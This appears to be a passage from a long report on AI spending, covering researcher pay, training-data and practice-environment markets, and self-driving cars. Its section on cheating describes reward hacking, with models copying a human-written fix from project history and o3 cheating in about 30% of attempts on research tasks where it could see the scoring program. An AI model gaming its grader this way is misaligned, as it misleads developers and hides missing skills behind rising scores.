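The best argument for paying so much is Aschenbrenner's, that better methods save costly compute. A researcher paid $200 million over four years costs $50 million a year. A lab that spends $9 billion a year on research compute, OpenAI's projected figure for 2025, recovers that cost if the researcher makes the compute 0.6% more productive. That seems possible for someone who knows which large experiments are worth running. At Z.ai, which spent $216 million on research compute over a year, the same researcher would have to make it 23% more productive. High pay therefore results partly from high spending on chips, and may fall if that spending does.

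That benefits the employer, but the field gains only if the researcher is more useful in the new job than in the old one. Pang's move probably met this condition, because Meta is among the five developers with the most compute and Apple is not. The moves of the eight researchers who left OpenAI for Meta may not have, because Meta had less compute than OpenAI by Epoch AI's estimates. But OpenAI had many people with similar experience and Meta had few, so Meta may have gained more than OpenAI lost.

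Salaries alone don't show whether bidding for researchers speeds up the whole field. Huxiu argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival got the person. Suppose a researcher would add one unit of output to whichever lab employs them. A lab that cares about its lead would value hiring them from its main rival at two units, because it gains one and the rival loses one, but the field's total output would stay the same. A very high salary is then much stronger evidence of intense rivalry than of what the researcher adds to AI as a whole.

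Researchers who change labs also bring knowledge with them, which could speed up the field even if their own output stays the same. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a "recipe", meaning the size of the model, the mix of data, and the many small choices that a paper leaves out. 智能涌现 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who worked on multimodal pre-training (for models that handle images and video as well as text) at Alibaba and moved to ByteDance in the second half of 2024. According to the article, he quickly helped ByteDance make a breakthrough that became the basis of its video model Seedance. Another researcher moved from Z.ai, which was strong at training coding agents, to Moonshot AI, where he worked on training them for the model K3.

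The article concludes that such moves spread methods through the industry and let its best labs achieve more. Its examples show only that followers catch up faster. Such moves can still advance the frontier, since recruits know which experiments failed and labs then duplicate less of each other's work. But the accounts come from recruiters and insiders, and nobody knows what ByteDance would have achieved without Zhou.

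Labs also guard against leaks, which slows the spread of ideas by other routes. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, and alleges that OpenAI used internal codenames to draw confidential information out of candidates. DeepMind tightened its publication rules to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. If competition is leading labs to publish less, knowledge that once reached everyone in a paper now reaches one rival at a time through hiring.

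Moves also interrupt work. Axios notes that research programs depend on trust and on teams that stay together. After Pang left, Apple had to appoint a successor and split a group in which most researchers had reported to one person. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have since left DeepMind. New companies have to rebuild training software and data pipelines that their founders' old employers already have, though some will try ideas that a large lab would have turned down.

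The harm to teaching may take the longest to appear. IT168's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026) cites a count by The Atlantic of more than 80 professors whom Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic hired from American universities over several years. Some of them taught philosophy or economics. *Birth of prominent scientists* found that researchers who began by publishing with a highly productive scientist later produced about 27% more papers a year than others. This correlation may arise because good students choose good supervisors, and labs train junior staff too. Still, if a professor who supervised five doctoral students now supervises none, the lab's gain somewhat weakens the workforce of the 2030s.

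High pay for beginners gives students a reason to enter the field, whereas a $200 million package mostly affects where an existing expert works. In China, doctoral interns doing core AI work can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day at the largest companies. Two years earlier, the average was about 10,000 yuan a month.

### Evidence from scientists who died

Economists have measured how star scientists affect the people around them, though not in AI. The effect is hard to isolate because good scientists choose good collaborators, who would do well anyway. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) avoids this problem by studying the sudden deaths of stars, which are unrelated to how promising their colleagues were.

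The economists started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the field, picked for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. The economists found 5,267 medical-school faculty who had published with the scientists who died. They matched nearly every one to a similar scientist whose star collaborator had not died, and compared how the two groups' output changed. They weighted each paper by how often its journal was cited.

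| Change after the star's death | Without matched controls | With matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| All of a collaborator's papers | −8.8% | −8.2% |
| Papers written without the star | −5.5% | −5.3% |

The drop became statistically clear three or four years after the death, and the collaborators never recovered. The paper's regression coefficients imply a drop of about 17% for the quarter of collaborators whose topics were closest to the star's, against 6.5% for the others. People at the star's institution lost no more than people elsewhere, and the star's links to the panels that award grants made no difference. The paper concludes that the colleagues had lost a source of ideas, more than a patron or help with the work. As a check, assigning random death dates to the collaborators of stars who had lived produced no effect.

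Each star had about 47 collaborators, so a 5.3% loss on papers written without the star equals the output of about 2.5 average collaborators. That is a large contribution on top of the star's own papers, but it is small next to the differences in AI pay, where $50 million a year is more than 30 times OpenAI's average share award. If stars in AI are worth their price, it must be mostly because of the compute they direct, which the study couldn't measure. Collaboration may also work differently in fields that depend on expensive equipment, as the study notes.

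A death also differs from a resignation because a dead scientist produces no more ideas, while Shazeer and Jumper are still working. At most, the study suggests how much their former colleagues may lose, and their new colleagues may gain about as much. Secrecy could make the loss larger in AI, because former colleagues can't read the star's later work.

The effect on a whole field can even be negative. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died early. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published far fewer papers in these subfields, but everyone else published 8.6% more on average. The extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited and came disproportionately from people new to the subfield. Azoulay and his coauthors infer that stars hold on to their position a bit too long.

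A field's progress may not depend mainly on its top researchers. A lab that pays a fortune for the people who built the current methods may also get more of the same methods. However, if a leading AI researcher stopped work, newcomers would have a harder time filling the gap than they would in biology, where an outsider could apply for a grant and start publishing. An outsider in AI needs a large cluster to test an idea at the frontier.

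### Meta before and after the hiring

Meta is the nearest thing to a test of what a lab gains by bidding for researchers. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 to disappointing reviews and allegations that it had trained the model on test questions, which a Meta executive denied at the time. The hiring drive followed in June. On April 8, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new lab. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) describes the model as rebuilt from scratch over nine months. Meta had given away its Llama models but kept this one closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that Meta's shares rose 6% on the day of the release. Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, in July.

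By Meta's own account, Muse Spark reached the capability of Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (Fortune's launch report, 2026). This is limited evidence that the hiring helped, because the two models came out a year apart. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, Meta may only have kept pace. If they improve threefold, Meta gained more than three times as much as the average developer. Part of that could be catching up, which is easier than leading, and Maverick may have been an inefficient model to start from.

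Meta's compute rose at the same time. Its capital spending grew by more than 80% in 2025, and it signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave late that year. Epoch AI thinks Meta probably also moved chips from its recommendation systems to frontier AI after promising recruits "industry-leading levels of compute". A separate unit was building what an internal memo called a "data engine" for the models. Any of these could have improved Muse Spark without Pang or the researchers from OpenAI. The promise of compute also helped attract them, so the effects of spending on chips and on people are hard to separate even in principle.

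Meta replaced much of the leadership of its AI research, rebuilt its methods and released a new model, Muse Spark, about nine months later, which weakens the claim that turnover always cripples a lab. If the People in AI figures are right, it did this with no more research scientists than before. Either the new people were better suited to the work, or the extra chips and better methods mattered more than the number of staff. Some expensive recruits left quickly, several of them for OpenAI, so Meta got less of their time than it had planned.

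To judge the effect on the whole field, we would need to know what OpenAI, Apple and the others would have produced if their researchers had stayed. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, weeks after losing the eight, but it had probably finished most of the work before they left. By September 2026 it had a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and there is no public sign that the departures held it back. OpenAI may have replaced the researchers easily, in which case their move to Meta did the field little harm and may have added a competitor. Or the rapid growth in OpenAI's compute may have hidden the effect of losing them.

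## Buying training data: experts, licenses and practice environments

Labs also buy the material their models learn from, including licensed archives, answers that experts write and grade, and simulated workplaces where models can practice. They spend much less on this than on chips, but a lab with poor training material will waste much of its compute.

### Licensed text, images and code

Labs use licensed material mostly in pre-training. They collect most of the text for that stage from the open web for free, but licenses give them access to paywalled archives, a steady supply of new material and some protection from lawsuits.

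The reported prices are low by the industry's standards. Reuters reported in early 2024, citing unnamed sources, that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Reddit's stock-market filing valued all its data-licensing contracts at $203 million over two to three years. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns the Journal, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. It also reported that Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The Google, OpenAI and Amazon deals would together cost about $135 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 30 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the deals also let the buyer show articles in chatbot answers, so only part of the price is for training.

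In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, to settle a copyright suit. In June the federal judge William Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use, which American law allows without the owner's consent, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies.

The settlement covered past conduct and gave Anthropic no license for future training, so the payment added no new capability. The same ruling allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. Assuming a price of about $30 a copy, which is a guess, half a million books would have cost $15 million, or 1% of the settlement. Other courts may rule differently, but under this ruling, buying books legally is a minor expense for a frontier lab.

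### Experts who write, grade and correct answers

Experts write or correct answers, and the lab trains its model to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Experts also compare the model's answers. The lab uses many such comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trains the first model to score well with the second. This lets the lab score any number of new answers with a limited number of paid judgments. Experts may also write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, which another model uses to grade answers.

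Prices vary widely. The Star's *AI data startup Turing triples revenue to $300 million* (2025) reports that one complex annotation can cost hundreds of dollars, according to the data company Turing, and that Meta used more than 10 million human annotations for its Llama 3 models. At $200 each, those would have cost over $2 billion. *RL Environments*, an anonymous explainer, cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that post-training, including instruction tuning, cost Meta over $50 million for Llama 3.1. If that estimate is close, most of the 10 million were quick judgments that cost a few dollars each. Lambert put the cost at under $1 million for the first Llama and $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2, so spending rose steeply even before labs turned to more specialized work.

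The companies that recruit these experts are private, and most of their revenue figures come from executives or from documents that reporters have seen. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, relays The Information's account of a financial document from Mercor, which began as a recruiting business. CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* includes an interview with Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner. Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* repeats a Forbes projection for Scale AI. The Surge AI figure comes from Moreau (2026), *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, published on a minor website that gives no source for it.

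| Company | Revenue | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Minor outlet, no source given |
| Scale AI | Over $1 billion | 2026, projected | Forbes |
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Financial document seen by The Information |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million a year | Rate in September 2026 | The company |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | The Star |

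The figure for Surge is plausible. Dataconomy (2025) put its 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, of more than $1 billion. Reuters put Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million and SemiAnalysis put it at more than $1.4 billion, so outsiders can't tell whether Scale has grown or shrunk since Meta bought almost half of it and hired away its chief executive. Several of Meta's rivals stopped using Scale after that deal, and in 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves frontier labs.

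Mercor has grown fastest among the larger firms. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in July 2026 that revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion, double the rate four months earlier. Counting Mercor at that rate, the five companies take in about $5 billion a year, though the figures come from different years and include work for ordinary businesses and governments. Goldman's estimate of AI investment for 2026 is 200 times as large.

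Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so its experts receive the money more directly than chipmakers' workers receive money spent on chips. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports payments of more than $4 million a day. Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), which announced $750 million of new funding at a $20 billion valuation, claims a network of more than five million experts. Split among all of them, $4 million a day would be 80 cents each, so most can't be working on a given day. At $100 an hour, the top rate in Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026), the money would pay for 40,000 hours, or 5,000 people working full days. Lower rates would mean more people, but still only thousands or tens of thousands.

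### How a practice environment works

A reinforcement-learning environment lets a lab train a model on whole jobs instead of single answers. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at environment startups, smaller labs and frontier labs about how these products work. One of their examples is a software repository with a bug.

The vendor takes a version of a real program that fails some of its tests and packages it with an operating system. The model gets a written instruction to fix the bug and tools to read and edit files and run commands. When it finishes, an automatic grader checks that the tests that failed now pass and that the others still do. The model scores 1 if both hold and 0 if not.

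The lab then has the model try the same task many times, often 64. In one common method, each attempt counts by how far it beat the average:

training signal = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts

If 4 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is about 0.06. The successful attempts get a signal of 0.94 and the failures get −0.06. The lab adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures slightly less likely. Over thousands of tasks, the model picks up habits that tend to work, such as running the tests before editing anything.

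If a model fails every attempt at a task or succeeds at every one, it learns nothing and the compute is wasted. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that the model already solved at least 2% or 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts include at least one success 73% of the time, compared with 27% at a 0.5% success rate. One lab researcher suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. This means a task is useful for only part of a model's development, and labs need a steady supply of harder ones.

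Most early environments covered mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Demand has moved towards office work. Vendors build copies of programs such as Excel or Slack, where the model has to make a pivot table or file an expense report. Mercor bought one such vendor, Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. According to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), Mercor's chief executive had invested in Deeptune before the purchase.

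### What environments cost

All the unit prices in the table come from Barber and Denain, who took the price of a simple website copy from SemiAnalysis and most of the others from unnamed interviewees.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| One very complex programming task | Up to $20,000, rarely |
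| Contract with a lab | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of copies of websites for its ChatGPT agent. Three hundred copies at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, which is little for a company that plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Estimates of Anthropic's total spending on practice environments differ by a factor of ten or more. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the venture-capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors that focus on coding and computer use. Wing's estimate excludes Anthropic's own teams and probably general data suppliers such as Surge, which would explain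 part of the gap. Anthropic also may never have spent the budget its executives discussed. Even $1 billion would be only about 8% of Anthropic's annualized spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

The compute for using a task may cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts, a price of $15 per million tokens and five training runs that reuse the task:

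0.5 × $15 × 64 × 5 = $2,400

Mechanize concludes that labs should pay for better tasks. It sells them and has reportedly worked with Anthropic, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The arithmetic supports paying more, within limits. If a lab spends $2,400 on compute for each task, a $500 task costs $2,900 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, so the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 1.5 times as much from it. But the $2,400 assumes a token price of $15, which is roughly what a customer pays, and a lab's own cost may be far lower. If it is 15% of the price, as Anthropic's average cost of serving customers was in early 2026, the compute costs $360, and the model has to learn 2.7 times as much from the better task. A lab that turns away customers for lack of chips should use a figure closer to $2,400.

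### Whether the skill carries over

Data is worth these sums only if it improves the model on tasks beyond those the lab bought. Labs seldom publish how a purchased dataset affected their models, so the clearest evidence comes from research papers, most of which used small or freely available data.

An early case was OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for training. People preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this data to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3. Raters who hadn't produced any of the training data also preferred the new model, and it followed some instructions in other languages, which were rare in that data. But it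 did worse than GPT-3 on several standard reading and translation tests, and mixing in more ordinary pre-training only narrowed the gap. The contractors' work mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had, which Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling.

Practice tasks give similar results within one kind of work. Pan and colleagues built 2,438 programming tasks for *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). They fine-tuned an open model on fewer than 500 successful attempts by stronger models. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software bugs, rose from 7% to about 21%. The test used different software projects from the training set, but both consisted of bug reports for code in the same programming language.

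In *SWE-RL* (2025), Wei and colleagues at Meta tested whether training on one skill improves less closely related ones. They trained a Llama model by reinforcement learning to repair software, scoring each attempt by how closely it matched the repair that human programmers had made. The model also improved on five other kinds of test, including mathematics and general knowledge. A version that learned from the same kind of data by imitation got worse on those tests on average, so the training method may matter as much as the data for transfer. The improvements outside programming were modest, though, and all five kinds of test were school-like, with definite answers.

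People who build and buy environments are less confident. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other skills, and a lab researcher wanted tasks that share common skills instead of unrelated ones. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a guide to environments, warns that agents trained only on tasks with known answers never learn to handle ambiguity, and that those trained only in clean simulations fail in real use. The guide bases this on experience, not an experiment, but it matches Ord's worry that reinforcement learning helps mainly where a computer can check the result.

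If skill carries over only to similar work, a lab has to buy tasks for each occupation separately. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks that nobody has yet tested models on. Buying 2,000 tasks for each of 800 occupations, at $2,000 per task, would cost $3.2 billion, which several labs could afford. But 2,000 tasks may not be enough to represent an occupation, since much of a real job involves a particular company's habits and unclear instructions.

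### Cheating, poor tasks and models as annotators

Graders measure success imperfectly, so a model can find a way to earn a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Reinforcement learning then strengthens that behavior. In a software task, for example, the model may look through the project's later history and copy the fix a human wrote. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of checking. Reward hacking remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

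METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 cheated more in the research tasks partly because it could see the whole scoring program. Flawed environments therefore do more damage than idle chips, because the lab pays to teach the model the wrong skill and rising scores hide the problem.

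Quality also falls when vendors expand. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many vendors use AI to quickly generate buggy copies of websites, which makes a large number of environments useless. Experts are easier to find than managers who can check their work, and some contractors secretly use language models to do the work for them. Business Insider surveyed more than 60 data workers, who often found the work monotonous and chaotic, according to Минфин. Security is a further risk. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach in March 2026, though Mercor said the effect on customers' data was very limited.

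Models already do much of the annotation openly. Snorkel's experts design tasks and rubrics, while AI does much of the checking. Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries, though it has only about 400 full-time staff and its contractors probably cost much more than either. *The Training Grounds* cites an automated system, AutoEnv, that produces environments for about $4 each. That is at most a fiftieth of the price of a commissioned task, but it doesn't include the cost of checking the environment's quality. A lab that trained on bad environments would waste compute worth far more than the money it saved.

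### Whether data could become the limit

A shortage of training data can slow progress even when data costs little, because a lab can't make up for missing tasks with more chips. In 2025, OpenAI had enough money but too little time to produce the post-training data it needed to apply its newest methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Vendors describe the same problem. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by how many tasks it could make at the required quality.

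Spending could still grow a great deal. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. If a quarter of that, $4.75 billion, went to reinforcement learning on purchased tasks, it would cover about two million tasks at Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of compute per task. Buying those tasks would cost $400 million at $200 each, or $4 billion at $2,000 each. The higher sum is about four-fifths of what the five data companies in the table earn in a year. One lab could afford it, but the industry might not find enough competent people to write the tasks.

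However, tasks are getting longer. According to Mechanize, Epoch AI has observed that the records of models' attempts are growing about fivefold in length each year. If that continues and token prices stay the same, each task will use five times as much compute a year later, so a lab will need fewer tasks to spend the same budget. Longer tasks will also be harder to write and check, so each will cost more.

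Exclusive contracts make the shortage worse for the field. A vendor can sell the same tasks to several labs, but a lab that pays four or five times as much for exclusive use gains an advantage over its rivals, which then have to commission their own. Labs have also been moving the work in-house, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins and partly to hide what they are training for. Smaller developers may depend more on shared sources such as Prime Intellect's open collection of environments.

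The shortage would ease if models learned to write sound tasks, because a lab could then use compute to produce data, much as it already uses compute for research labor. Ratner expects that all the data labs find valuable will include some human work for the foreseeable future. He also expects all of it to need automation, because people alone can't keep up with its growing complexity.

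## Self-driving cars: a case where capital outran capability

Self-driving cars are an AI product that arrived years late despite heavy investment. In the 2010s, car makers, technology companies and venture-capital funds put tens of billions of dollars into them, and several promised a large service by about 2020. In late 2026, one American company, Alphabet's Waymo, runs driverless taxis at scale. Uber, Ford and General Motors, once among its best-funded rivals, have all stopped building robotaxis.

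### What companies promised and what they spent

The forecasts came from the people in charge of the work.

| Forecast | Made in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla: complete autonomy in about two years | December 2015 | Small driverless services; Tesla owners must still supervise their cars |
| Ford: a ride-hailing car without steering wheel or pedals, in volume, in 2021 | August 2016 | No such car; Ford stopped funding its developer in 2022 |
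| GM: robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | November 2017 | GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, starting in 2020, enough for a million trips a day | March 2018 | Almost 4,000 vehicles and about 71,000 trips a day |

Waymo came closest, opening rides without a safety driver to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. A driverless taxi did exist by the promised date, but only in one place. These executives had seen their companies' unreleased systems and invested billions in them, yet they were still wrong by years. Their record counts against treating today's data-center budgets as a sign that AI companies know something large is coming.

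Estimates of the total investment vary with what they include. The newsletter writer futuresin (2022), in *Google still Owns the Robo-Taxi Future*, put it at over $100 billion, and an article on the website TechYes mentions estimates of more than $160 billion. Neither gives a breakdown. McKinsey's *Mobility’s future* does, for investment from 2010 to late 2020. It counts $206 billion for autonomous-vehicle technology and "smart mobility" together, including:

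- $83 billion for ride-hailing companies;
- $51 billion for semiconductors;
- $36 billion for parts of driver-assistance systems.

The remaining $36 billion covers scooters and car-sharing as well as the developers of self-driving software. Some of the semiconductor money also paid for no new engineering. McKinsey's *Looking under the hood*, a later edition of the count, includes $31.5 billion for the chip designer Arm and $17.4 billion for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Most of that money went to the companies' previous shareholders when SoftBank bought Arm and Intel bought Mobileye.

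McKinsey's totals, however, leave out what companies spent in-house. McKinsey estimates that car makers allocated more than $200 billion to new technologies after 2014, about 80% of it to electric vehicles, which left about $40 billion for self-driving and other projects. Adding this to the $36 billion gives about $76 billion, before Alphabet's own spending on Waymo. Total spending on self-driving cars by 2020 was therefore probably below $100 billion, but nobody can be sure. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend $100 billion on capital projects about every seven weeks in 2026.

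### Uber, Argo AI and Cruise

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. The car was in autonomous mode with a test driver at the wheel (Naked Capitalism, 2023). In December 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a startup in the same field, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

Argo AI started in 2017 with $1 billion from Ford, and Volkswagen invested later. Both stopped funding it in October 2022. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. The two car makers absorbed parts of the company, and Lyft, which also held a stake, lost nearly $136 million.

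Cruise lasted longest. GM bought it in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. By 2023 it was running driverless taxis in San Francisco and expanding to other cities. That October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of leaving the dragging out of its first account. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere. In December 2024 GM ended its funding, citing growing competition and the time and money Cruise would need to expand.

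### Why the money did not finish the job

In an interview quoted in strangecosmos's *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's self-driving research for five years, calls the work a "march of nines". Each added nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. A good demonstration needs only the first one or two nines.

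Driving needs about five nines of reliability. On the kinds of street where Waymo operates, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, by Waymo's published benchmark. Waymo's rides in California average 4.25 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A robotaxi therefore matches human drivers only if it completes about 99.998% of its rides without an injury crash. A car that managed 99% would impress visitors but have injury crashes about 600 times as often as a human driver.

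The remaining failures come from many different situations, each of them rare. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists some recent examples from Waymo, whose cars passed school buses with their stop arms out, drove into flooded streets, shut down during a power cut and disrupted traffic around a fireworks display.

Freeway construction is one such case that has been hard to fix. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 vehicles in its fleet and updated the software, then began returning to freeways on July 29. On November 5, three cars entered another closed work zone. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) covers events up to the DMV's ban on November 11. Waymo had raised $16 billion in February,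 so a shortage of money doesn't explain the second failure. More money can pay for more engineers and simulated construction sites, but engineers first have to know which situations the software misreads.

Money helps more with proving that a car is safe. As a rule of thumb, to show with 95% confidence that a type of crash happens less often than a given rate per mile, a developer has to drive 3 ÷ (that rate) miles without one. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, so showing that a car does better takes about 14 million miles without such a crash. The U.S. has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a similar test for deaths takes roughly 250 million miles. At 50,000 miles per car each year, 100 cars would need 50 years to drive that far, and 5,000 cars would need one. Waymo passed 250 million driverless miles only in the second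 quarter of 2026.

A company can't responsibly put 5,000 driverless cars on the road until it has good reason to think they are safe. Before then, extra cars need extra test drivers, and each large software change weakens the evidence from earlier miles. More spending could have shortened this stage by some years, mostly for a company whose software was already close to ready.

Regulation probably delayed the industry less than the technology did. Most American states were eager to attract developers, as TechYes' article points out, but federal rules did hold back cars without a steering wheel. In July 2026, Amazon's Zoox received the first exemption that lets a company charge for rides in such cars. *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) reports that the exemption covers at most 2,500 cars a year. Companies can pay for lawyers and safety studies,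 but agencies still take time to decide.

More money would probably not have saved Cruise. It was already adding cities when its car encountered a situation its engineers hadn't prepared it for, and a larger fleet would have encountered such situations sooner. Cruise then lost the trust of regulators. California has since adopted rules that let the DMV restrict part of a service, which is why Waymo lost access only to freeways in November 2026.

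### Waymo, Tesla and Zoox in late 2026

Waymo offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the company's weekly ride counts for 2023 and 2025, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* cites TechCrunch's figures for 2024 and 2026.

| Date | Rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
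| 2026 | over 500,000 |

Waymo's rides grew about fivefold a year until April 2025. eWeek suggested that at that rate Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026. Instead, ridership took most of a year or more to double, and in November 2026 Waymo still put its weekly volume at over half a million. In California, which has about 357,000 weekly rides, September's total was 50% higher than a year earlier but only 8% above April's peak.

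Waymo's safety record covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row reflects about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo chose the method, but it relies on crash reports that federal rules require, and Waymo publishes the data. The second row depends partly on assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage 74%, which is still large. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo had its worst problems in 2026.

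Independent research supports a smaller safety advantage for a broader class of crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report, but a higher rate of them than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, where its early record may have been based on few miles.

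Rising crash counts can be misleading when a fleet is growing. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the company's crash rate per mile fell, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Quartz (2026) mentions two limits that more miles only partly remove: Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare.

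Waymo's business is less mature than its driving. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of its California miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second, and the cars needed help from remote staff about four times per 100 rides. Assuming a fare of $20, which is a guess, half a million rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year. Waymo raised about 40 times that in 2026, counting the $16 billion and a first loan of $5 billion in October, which El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) links to its expansion. The company plans to carry its first passengers in Madrid in 2027 and to reach Toronto in 2028.

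Tesla is much further behind. It opened public rides in the two-seat Cybercab in Austin in September 2026, and federal regulators began an investigation the next day. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* cites Electrek's count of 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mile an hour. Tesla says its cars drove more than 3.11 million miles without a safety monitor between January and mid-October and injured nobody, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, which was written using AI.

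If Tesla's claim is right, it is mildly encouraging. Over that distance, human drivers crashing at the rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark would have had about ten injury crashes, and Waymo's cars one or two. But Tesla keeps to slow streets in small areas, where human drivers would also crash less. The distance is also far too short to judge serious injuries, since human drivers would have averaged only about half a serious-injury crash over it.

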